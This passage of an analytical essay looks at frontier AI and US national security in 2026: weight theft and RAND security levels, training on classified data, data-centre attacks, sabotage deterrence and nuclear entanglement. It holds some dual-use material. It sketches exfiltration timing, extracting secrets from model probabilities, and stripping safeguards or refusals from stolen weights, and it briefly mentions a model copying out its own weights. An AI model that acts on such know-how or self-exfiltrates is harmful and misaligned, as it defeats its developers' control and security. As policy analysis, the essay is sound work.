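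VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added that Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

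The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It could sincerely say so even if it had asked for a pause in one small field. The companies' consultation with the government is well documented because they describe it themselves. Reports of the request for a pause rely on unnamed sources, and reports of a wider system of secret reviews rely on them even more.

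### Capability or classified use

These events are good evidence that the most advanced models have strategic value. Officials restricted who could use them, worried about China obtaining them, and assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models needed special treatment. The value seems to have come from what the models could do. Under the June order, a model qualifies by its cyber abilities, regardless of how widely the military or other agencies use it.

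The timing also suggests that the government imposed the controls because of the models' capabilities. It withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the Pentagon was removing their maker's products from its networks. GPT-5.6 was new, and the models behind the cryptographic findings were unreleased, so commanders can't have used any of them long enough to depend on them.

Governments have long controlled dangerous goods that they don't depend on. They ban exports of nerve agent ingredients, for example, because of what buyers could make. They protect strategic infrastructure, by contrast, to keep their own forces working. In June the US government caused a shutdown that cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, which is hard to reconcile with protecting something it relied on.

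Classified deployment arguably still mattered, because it taught officials how useful the models were. By April 2026, defense and intelligence staff had used Claude for well over a year, and Hegseth had valued it enough to threaten to force its developer to supply it. The July 2025 contracts also required four developers to tell the Pentagon what future models might do. Officials with that experience would have been quicker to believe a warning about Mythos than officials who had only read about chatbots. When the companies found weaknesses in cryptography, they already had cleared employees and government contacts to report them to.

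Deployment probably helped in this way, and the contracts may also have given the government leverage. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI saw the Pentagon punish Anthropic over its contract months before the request about GPT-5.6. But officials had other ways to learn what Mythos could do. Anthropic announced its abilities publicly, and the talks included the Treasury secretary, who does not run military networks. In Britain, intelligence agencies got access through the AI Security Institute. The June controls would probably have followed the announcement of Mythos even if no commercial model had ever run on a classified network.

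Intelligence officials gained a larger role in AI policy that autumn. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force told AI developers to report incidents and began work on a 120-day schedule, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's involvement almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. He calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models. Its expertise in hacking and codes would have made it an obvious choice for that work whether or not it had AI on its own networks.

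The NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview despite the designation is the best sign in these events that the government needed a particular model. That need may not have lasted long. Less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials were concerned enough about an OpenAI model to limit its release too. If their concern was about abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, the NSA soon had a second American company to turn to.

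## Theft and classification of model weights

US intelligence officials feared in 2026 that China might steal the AI developers' research. Model weights are the most compact thing a thief could take. Putting a model on a classified network adds a well-guarded copy but doesn't make the developer's own copies any safer.

### Copying a terabyte

A trillion-weight model stored as a one-terabyte file takes up eight trillion bits. An intruder could copy it over a line that carries a billion bits a second in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. The thief would need a server with about eight high-end AI chips to run the model, and many more servers to offer it to a whole army.

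The size of the file also helps the defender, because a model's written answers are tiny by comparison. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same copy takes about 93 days, and someone may well notice. But the developer also has to send weights to new data centres and cloud partners, so a faster route usually exists. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

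An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so a foreign intelligence service trying to steal model weights would have to recruit someone with access or tamper with equipment before it was delivered. This is harder than breaking in remotely, but possible. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks.

A thief needs only one copy and will target the one that is easiest to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a foreign service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the copy on the classified network and a 1 in 50 chance of stealing one from the developer. If the two attempts are independent, the service's chance of getting at least one copy is about 2.1% a year. Fully protecting the government's copy would reduce that only to 2%, while halving the risk at the developer would reduce it to about 1.1%.

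### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

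| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying common passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | A hacker scanning many companies for an unpatched server |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A gang that bribes an employee |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A foreign agency with the developer on a long list of targets |
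| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agency spending years on this one developer |

RAND considered robust protection against state-level attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would require help from the national security community, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Since then, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of requirements for the top security level. It asks for data-centre rules that also let people work productively, which matters because researchers use the weights every day. The existence of the standard doesn't mean that any developer meets it.

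### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under measures it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The measures were meant to make its models harder to misuse and their weights harder to steal, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve those measures. Only its recommendations for the whole industry go further. If a model could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, or could automate AI research, the policy says developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

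An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. This argument is reasonable if rivals have equally capable models that are easier to steal, but weaker when Anthropic's model is clearly ahead, because a thief then can't get the same capabilities elsewhere.

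The policy also includes plans for "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic calls such plans public goals on which it will grade itself, not firm commitments. The company therefore does not promise that it could protect its own copies of Claude from a determined attack by a foreign state, even when the military uses the same model. The policy is voluntary and does not bind OpenAI, Google or SpaceX.

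Anthropic's stated reasons for guarding model weights mostly concern what a criminal or terrorist could do with them. Its February 2026 risk report listed weight security among its defences against chemical and biological weapons. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August the models' hacking ability had become the biggest cause of changes to the report, including changes to its appendix on weight security. The post noted that the scaling policy still had no threshold for hacking.

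### What US policy asks for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan as requiring these centres to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That phrase roughly describes the attackers at SL5. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST (the government's standards institute) would lead work on the technical standards, according to McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

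For the companies' own systems, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed cooperation, which Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* describes as the government helping the private sector to protect its inventions. The plan also encouraged developers to publish the weights of some models, partly because many governments and businesses have data they can't send to an outside vendor. The government evidently did not regard all weights as secrets.

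*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense law Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to impose the requirements on its contractors. The framework must cover theft, tampering and insider threats, and the definition of what to protect includes model weights. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes the computers used for intelligence and for commanding forces.

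Section 1513 could apply to the developer's own copies of the weights, because it covers companies that develop or store a system for the Pentagon as well as those that host it. If the Pentagon applied it that way, a developer that took on classified work would have to guard its commercial data centres better too. But the law applies to AI systems "acquired" by the Pentagon, and a company might argue that the Pentagon had bought a service without acquiring the weights. The Pentagon must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development and tailor the rules narrowly. Congress required a progress update within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework.

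On 2 June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Its list of serious incidents at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon includes theft of weights, attempted theft, serious weaknesses that could allow theft, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out. The wording isn't limited to copies on military networks, so a theft from a developer's commercial data centre would presumably count. The bill had not become law.

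The Commerce Department used existing export controls against two Anthropic models in June. These controls restrict whom a developer may give access to a model, but they don't make the model's weights harder to steal.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train models on classified data. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents but could not be trained on them. According to The Decoder, the training material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, require company employees to have clearances to see it, and first test how well the models performed with unclassified data. The resulting models would be separate versions for military use, according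 to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

There is little public sign that this training has begun. In September Vincent reported on "military-tuned" models, but these were on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform where the Pentagon would be unlikely to put a model trained on classified data. For classified networks, Emil Michael mentioned only newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

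Such training is attractive because intelligence reports contain abbreviations, formats and kinds of sensor data that rarely appear in public text. A model trained on a million of these reports would probably interpret new ones more accurately.

### How a model can reveal its training data

A model may learn a passage word for word if the passage appears many times in the training data or resembles nothing else there. A user who types the beginning may then get the rest. Researchers have extracted names, contact details and long passages from language models this way.

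The model can also reveal a secret without quoting its training data. Suppose a foreign ministry has 1,000 officials and one of them is an American source. A model with no inside knowledge, asked to complete a sentence naming the source, might give each official a probability of about 0.1%. A model trained on the source's reports might give one official 20%. That wouldn't prove the official is the source, but a counterintelligence officer would know whom to put under surveillance.

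Someone with the weights can calculate these probabilities directly and ask millions of questions without a filter or a log. They can also put the same questions to the developer's commercial model. Where the answers differ sharply, the classified training is a likely reason.

Developers can lower the risk by removing names and duplicates from the training data. They can also add random noise during training to limit the influence of any single document, but this tends to make the model less accurate.

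### When weights become secret

Under US rules, anyone who restates classified information in a new form has to keep its classification. Whether a model's weights restate the documents used in training is debatable, because nobody can read a secret in a list of a trillion numbers, and training on those documents may have barely changed most of the numbers. But an official who declared the weights unclassified would be asserting that nobody could get a secret out of them, which no test can establish. The cautious choice is to classify the weights as highly as the most sensitive document in the training data.

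That would also create a problem inside the agencies, which give people access only to the secrets they need. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that an analyst working on Iraq should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, he said, "compartmentalization goes out the window".

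An agency could train a different model for each group of users, but the number of models would grow quickly. Three compartments of secrets allow seven combinations of access, and ten allow 1,023. Most agencies would probably train a few models on widely shared material and leave out the most sensitive reports, which may be the ones analysts most want help with.

The alternative is to give an unchanged model the documents it needs for each question, which is how the models on classified networks already work.

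| | Reads documents at the time of use | Trained on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | Change, and may become classified |
| Access | Software can check the user's clearance for each document | Any user might draw out anything the model learned |
| Withdrawing a document | Staff delete it from the database | The developer may have to train again from an earlier version |
| New commercial model | The agency installs it and tests it again | The developer also has to repeat the classified training |
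| Best at | Exact and recent facts, with a source to check | Jargon, formats and patterns spread over many documents |

For most questions about particular events, having a model read the reports is better than training it on them, because an analyst needs to see which report a claim came from. Training has an advantage for material that a commercial model can't interpret at all, such as the output of a secret sensor.

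A model's weights don't change when it reads classified material, but the prompts, answers and stored records on the machine still contain secrets. The drive that holds the weights normally can't leave the network without special approval. This restriction depends on where a copy has been, so it doesn't apply to an identical file in the developer's commercial data centre.

### Updates, staff and ownership

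If a developer trained a separate military version, it would have to maintain two models. Suppose it releases a new commercial model every three months, and the classified training, testing and approval take five months. Even if several teams work in parallel, each military version will be based on a model that is five months old when it arrives and eight months old when the next version replaces it. An agency that installs the commercial weights unchanged can skip the extra training and update sooner.

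Only cleared employees could work on the military version, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies rely on. The restriction would also complicate repairs, because a cleared engineer who found a flaw in the military model might not be free to describe it to colleagues who maintain the commercial one, even if both had the flaw.

The Pentagon would not necessarily own weights trained on its data. Most of the model's knowledge would still come from the developer's earlier training, but training on the government's documents would restrict where the weights could be stored. The developer might therefore own the weights but be able to keep them only in an approved building, and the Pentagon might have no right to give the weights it holds to another contractor for improvement.

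It was already unclear what access and rights the Pentagon had to the weights of ordinary models. After the July 2025 contracts, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he wanted to know whether the companies had supplied their raw weights. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring rights in military AI systems has become conflicted, and points out that the Pentagon needs to be able to modify and upgrade them. A contract for classified training would have to settle this before training starts. Otherwise, if the Pentagon dropped the developer, it might have to repeat the work on a competitor's model.

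### What a thief would gain from a government version

If the government and commercial versions of a model have the same weights, a thief gains nothing extra by stealing the government copy. Even the commercial weights may be more powerful than the product the public uses. Fable 5, for example, is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states in the model's system card that the two have the same underlying weights, so someone who stole them could run the model without the added safeguards and would in effect have Mythos 5.

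Stealing a version trained to refuse less, like Claude Gov, would save a thief some work, but a competent team with a model's weights can usually train away most refusals itself, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. The thief might also learn from the government version's behaviour which tasks its customers cared about.

An adversary that stole the government version's weights could test thousands of misleading reports on its own copy until it found one that the model summarized wrongly, and then plant that report where American analysts would collect it. Commercial weights stolen from the developer would work almost as well if the two versions are similar. Retraining the government version might defeat some of these tricks, but probably not all.

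A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Outsiders can't use this method on a government version on an isolated network because they can't send it questions, but they can still use it on the related commercial model.

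The weights also do not give a thief the methods needed to build the next model. In a later study, RAND found those methods harder to protect than the weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, while a developer can keep weights in a few secure places.

The theft of weights trained on classified data could do harm for much longer than the theft of a commercial model, which loses much of its value once better models appear, often within a year. If the weights encode the identities of an agency's sources, their theft could endanger those people for the rest of their lives.

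## Military dependence on AI developers' data centres

An attacker who can't steal a model could try to destroy the machines it needs. Classified cloud regions run finished models for analysts, who would lose access immediately if their region failed. New models are trained in the developers' commercial data centres, so destroying a training cluster would delay the next model but leave users with the current one.

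### Machines in the classified regions

Private companies own most of the machines that run commercial models on classified networks. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and calls it the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It opened a Secret region in 2017 and has since added a second region at each level.

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion more in its government cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The money would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, including capacity for GovCloud, which handles unclassified work. Amazon's announcement doesn't show how much is for secret data. Amazon planned to start building in 2026, so most of the new capacity probably isn't running yet.

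If each AI chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the planned 1.3-gigawatt expansion could power about 870,000 chips. A server with eight such chips, enough to run one copy of a trillion-weight model, would use 12 kilowatts. Even 1% of the expansion could therefore run about 1,000 copies, each serving many analysts. Agents that work for hours on a single task would use up this capacity much faster than people asking for summaries.

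Microsoft has three cloud regions for secret data and the isolated system it announced for the intelligence agencies in 2024. Google sells isolated cloud systems approved for secret and top secret work. These facts don't show how many chips either company has in those systems. Los Alamos is an exception, because OpenAI's o3 ran on the laboratory's own supercomputer instead of a company's.

Amazon's government regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. A fire in a commercial data centre should therefore not disrupt a secret region. But Amazon owns both, and they probably share many suppliers and designs, so a flaw in one could also exist in the other.

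Inference is also easier to spread out than training. A server that answers an analyst's question doesn't need to communicate with a server answering someone else's, so an agency with five equal sites that loses one keeps four-fifths of its capacity. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so they need a very fast network and usually sit close together. A single strike could stop the whole run, although the developer could resume from the last saved weights if it kept a copy elsewhere.

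### A model that stops improving

A model on a classified network would keep working if its developer lost its main training cluster, because a static model doesn't need its developer to run. If the developer somehow lost all its own copies, the classified copy would survive, though someone would need special approval to take the drive holding it out of the building.

The military would gradually fall behind users of newer models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about threefold in 180 days and tenfold in a year:

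- 180 days is about 5.9 months, and 2^(5.9 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.1
- One year is 12 months, and 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.1

If a model were frozen when it could complete half of all eight-hour tasks, the newest models would be able to complete half of all 25-hour tasks after 180 days and half of all 80-hour tasks after a year.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put the one-year gap between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect the eight hours in the example much more than the ratio between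 old and new models.

The meaning of a tenfold gap is less clear. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models further in them. Nobody can automatically check whether a summary of forty intelligence reports left out the right things, so models may improve more slowly at writing such summaries.

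Equal multiples in time horizon can also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models of late 2026 have horizons well above 30 minutes, so a tenfold gap between them should reflect a real difference in ability.

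How much the military would suffer from relying on a frozen model depends on the work. An office that uses the model to tidy up daily reports would get the same quality as before and might not mind for a year. A team defending a network would have more reason to worry, because an attacker with a newer model could find software flaws that the team's model had missed.

The Pentagon could adopt a competitor's next model if only one developer lost its cluster, though it would have to repeat the kind of work it did to replace Claude. If every American developer lost its clusters at once, there would be no newer American model to adopt, and the United States would fall behind other countries.

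### How long a new training run would take

The length of a training run is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) it needs divided by the number the cluster can do each second. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days. That speed is about 40% of the peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

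10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

| Size of the run | On 20,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 14 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 4 years | 289 days |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable size for a frontier model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. His colleague Sam McCandlish agreed and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has suggested since June that rules for large developers should cover models trained with as few as 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a run of that size in three days.

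Anthropic's word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the company. With three times as many operations, the run would take 87 days instead of 29. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Chips often work less efficiently in those stages, so 29 days may be a little optimistic.

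The estimate also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to learn which data and settings work, and they sometimes have to restart a run that goes wrong. A developer that had lost its cluster would also have to find chips first. Suppose it needed 60 days to rent them and move its work, 29 days for the run, and 60 days for repeated runs and testing, and the government then took 30 days to approve the model. The military would wait 179 days, with the run itself taking up about a sixth of that time. Over the same period, its old model would fall threefold behind.

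Those 60 days to find chips are the most uncertain part. Few companies have 100,000 idle AI chips, so a cloud provider would have to take them from other customers. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the developer priority, which would be a more ordinary use of the law than forcing Anthropic to drop its usage limits. Amazon's government regions might also have room in a few years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts, a little over a tenth of the planned expansion, and Amazon lists model training among the services it will offer there. The developer would then have to bring uncleared researchers, or their work, into a government region.

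If the developer insisted on rebuilding its own data centre, the delay could last years. The Pentagon therefore depends less on any one building than on the country having spare chips and the developer keeping its researchers. McCandlish's point about algorithms suggests the researchers would be especially hard to replace. Losing them would probably set a developer back more than losing a cluster in a bombing.

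### The case for sabotaging a rival's AI

Some strategists expect governments to attack each other's training clusters. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, summarizes their reasoning. A great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. It would therefore stop the rival by force, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on the computers and their power supply.

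Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat of sabotage alone could deter a dangerous project. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of terrible punishment after an attack, so it works even if the attack can't be stopped, but a threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would stop the project or delay it for a long time.

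A single strike on a training cluster might not delay a developer enough. If the developer can resume work on rented chips within six months, the saboteur has to hit several companies' clusters, or keep hitting one. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a capable model may no longer need one. That would also make it harder for a saboteur to find targets. But a serious attempt at superintelligence would probably need far more computing power than an ordinary model, including for experiments, which would make it easier to find and disrupt. Hackers who quietly corrupted a project's code might also delay it longer than a missile would, because the developer would have to work out which results it could still trust.

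Governments would also find it hard to know when to act, because a model's abilities, unlike a missile launch, develop gradually and often in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic used models unavailable to outsiders to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so a foreign government watching only their public products would have underestimated both companies. A government with poor information might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, or wait too long.

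In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by pointing to measures that could keep deterrence stable. The Center for AI Safety's list of such measures includes clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and building data centres away from cities. Openness would help rivals avoid mistakes, but the same information would help an attacker. Moving data centres out of cities would save lives in a strike, but might also make a government more willing to order the strike.

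Proponents of the argument expect attacks because of what a future model might do, so a laboratory that had never worked with the Pentagon could also be a target. Military contracts might still matter to a foreign government deciding whether a strike was justified. The laws of war allow attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to an enemy's military action. A data centre running a model for a military headquarters fits that description much better than one training a model the military might buy.

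### Iranian attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran has already attacked commercial data centres, though none is known to have been training a frontier model. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the very largest), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the region had outages.

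The strikes took two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirates region offline. An availability zone is a site, or a group of sites, with its own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working when another zone fails. This design protects well against a fire or a broken transformer, which rarely affects two zones on the same day, but less well against deliberate attacks by an enemy who knows where the zones are. Microsoft's regions for secret data are much farther apart and would be harder to hit together.

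Iran's published reasons for its attacks don't mention AI. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reports that the Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres helped the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". This explanation is odd because a drone strike reveals little about what a building does. Amazon attributed the damage in Bahrain to a nearby explosion, which could mean that the drone missed or was aimed at something else. Fars may also have chosen its explanation after the attack.

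On 31 March Iranian state media threatened American technology companies. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* names twelve of them, including Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Nvidia, Apple and HP. The inclusion of HP, a printer maker, suggests that the companies were not chosen for supplying military AI. Two days later the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. It called the strikes a response to "the killing of Iranians", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

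Journalists and analysts linked the attacks to AI. Kahn noted that the US military ran Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* called the attacks a sign of AI's critical role in the American war effort. According to that article, the military ran the unclassified version of Claude there. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. The classified models should have been safe, since Amazon keeps its secret regions separate from its commercial ones. Iran at least claimed to be attacking military computing, but there is no good evidence that it was trying to deprive American forces of an AI model.

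The attacks still showed how exposed data centres are. Operators have guarded them against spies and intruders with fences and cameras, which can't stop a drone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers, which are often outside, could take a data centre fully offline. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, asked senior officials in several countries about such risks and found that "basically no one" was thinking about them systematically.

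Iran may have had a similar experience. NDTV reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran that March.

### Entanglement

Amazon's classified regions are separate from the cloud that banks use, so Kahn overstates the case, at least for the hardware, in writing that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations "has largely vanished". But an enemy looking at satellite pictures may not be able to tell the two kinds of data centre apart, or may not believe what it is told about them. Scholars of nuclear strategy have long studied a similar problem.

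*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" to mean interactions between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. A common case is a system that serves both, such as a satellite that detects nuclear missiles and helps shoot down conventional ones. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls a strike on such a system an "incidental attack" when the attacker only wants to win the conventional war but also damages the other side's nuclear command.

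The victim can't see the attacker's motive. Russia's early-warning radars, for example, also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb one to protect its satellites. Russia might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and that the Americans had just blinded it. Acton and his colleagues describe several ways in which such a situation could get worse:

- **Crisis instability.** A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons disperses them, threatens to use them, or in the extreme case uses them first.
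- **Misinterpreted warning.** A country wrongly reads a conventional attack on its sensors or communications as preparation for a nuclear one.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The United States plans to destroy some enemy nuclear weapons before they can be fired. If it is losing the systems it needs for that, it may feel pressure to act while it still can.

A military could similarly misread an attack on an AI data centre. Suppose a country attacks an American training cluster to slow down a future model, and a classified cloud region in the same state loses power because it shares the cluster's grid. American commanders would see their analysts' tools fail during the attack and might reasonably think a war had started, although the attacker wanted to avoid one.

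Cyber operations are even easier to misread. Acton and his colleagues warn that the victim may think that code designed only to collect intelligence is a weapon designed to damage a system. An intruder may need much the same access to copy a model's weights as to wipe them. A developer that discovers an intruder and the government it reports to can't be sure which the intruder plans to do.

The comparison with a satellite has limits because losing a language model is less likely to lead to nuclear war. A country that loses its early-warning satellites has less time, perhaps only minutes, to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. When a headquarters loses a language model, its staff have to read the reports themselves. The delay could cost lives in a conventional battle, but it gives nobody a reason to launch a nuclear weapon. The danger would be much greater if the model were part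 of the nuclear command system.

Some of Acton's remedies would suit data centres too. He thinks the simplest is to make officials aware that an attack may have a different purpose from the one they fear, and he proposes putting a senior official in charge of this. He also suggests designing command systems that can better withstand an incidental attack. For AI, that could mean placing classified regions far from large commercial clusters, on separate power supplies, and making sure staff can still do urgent work without a model. Acton would also like a norm against cyber interference with command systems, but admits that countries would find it very hard to define.

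### Frontier models and nuclear command

The best-documented deployments of frontier models are outside nuclear command. Claude ran in Maven, which headquarters use for intelligence and conventional targeting, and the models on GenAI.mil handle unclassified work. OpenAI's o3 came closest to nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, which designs them, but the researchers who use it there have no part in deciding whether to launch one. These cases don't rule out a frontier model in the nuclear command system, since the government would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

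US policy has focused on keeping people in control. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements predate the second Trump administration and most of the agreements for classified networks.

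The word "informing" matters most for language models. The president would decide whether to order a launch, perhaps within minutes, based on what others had reported, and a model might have selected some of that information. Using a model to write summaries doesn't break a rule that only a person may order a launch.

Models could also get closer to nuclear command through routine work. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to help at combatant commands, one of which, US Strategic Command, is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Its staff write budgets, plan exercises and read intelligence, as staff at other commands do, and a model that helped with this work would not be part of nuclear command. An adversary might doubt that, especially if the intelligence reports the model summarized for conventional planning also went to the officers who watch for a nuclear attack. In that case,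 a strike on the data centre could look to both sides like the incidental attacks Acton describes.
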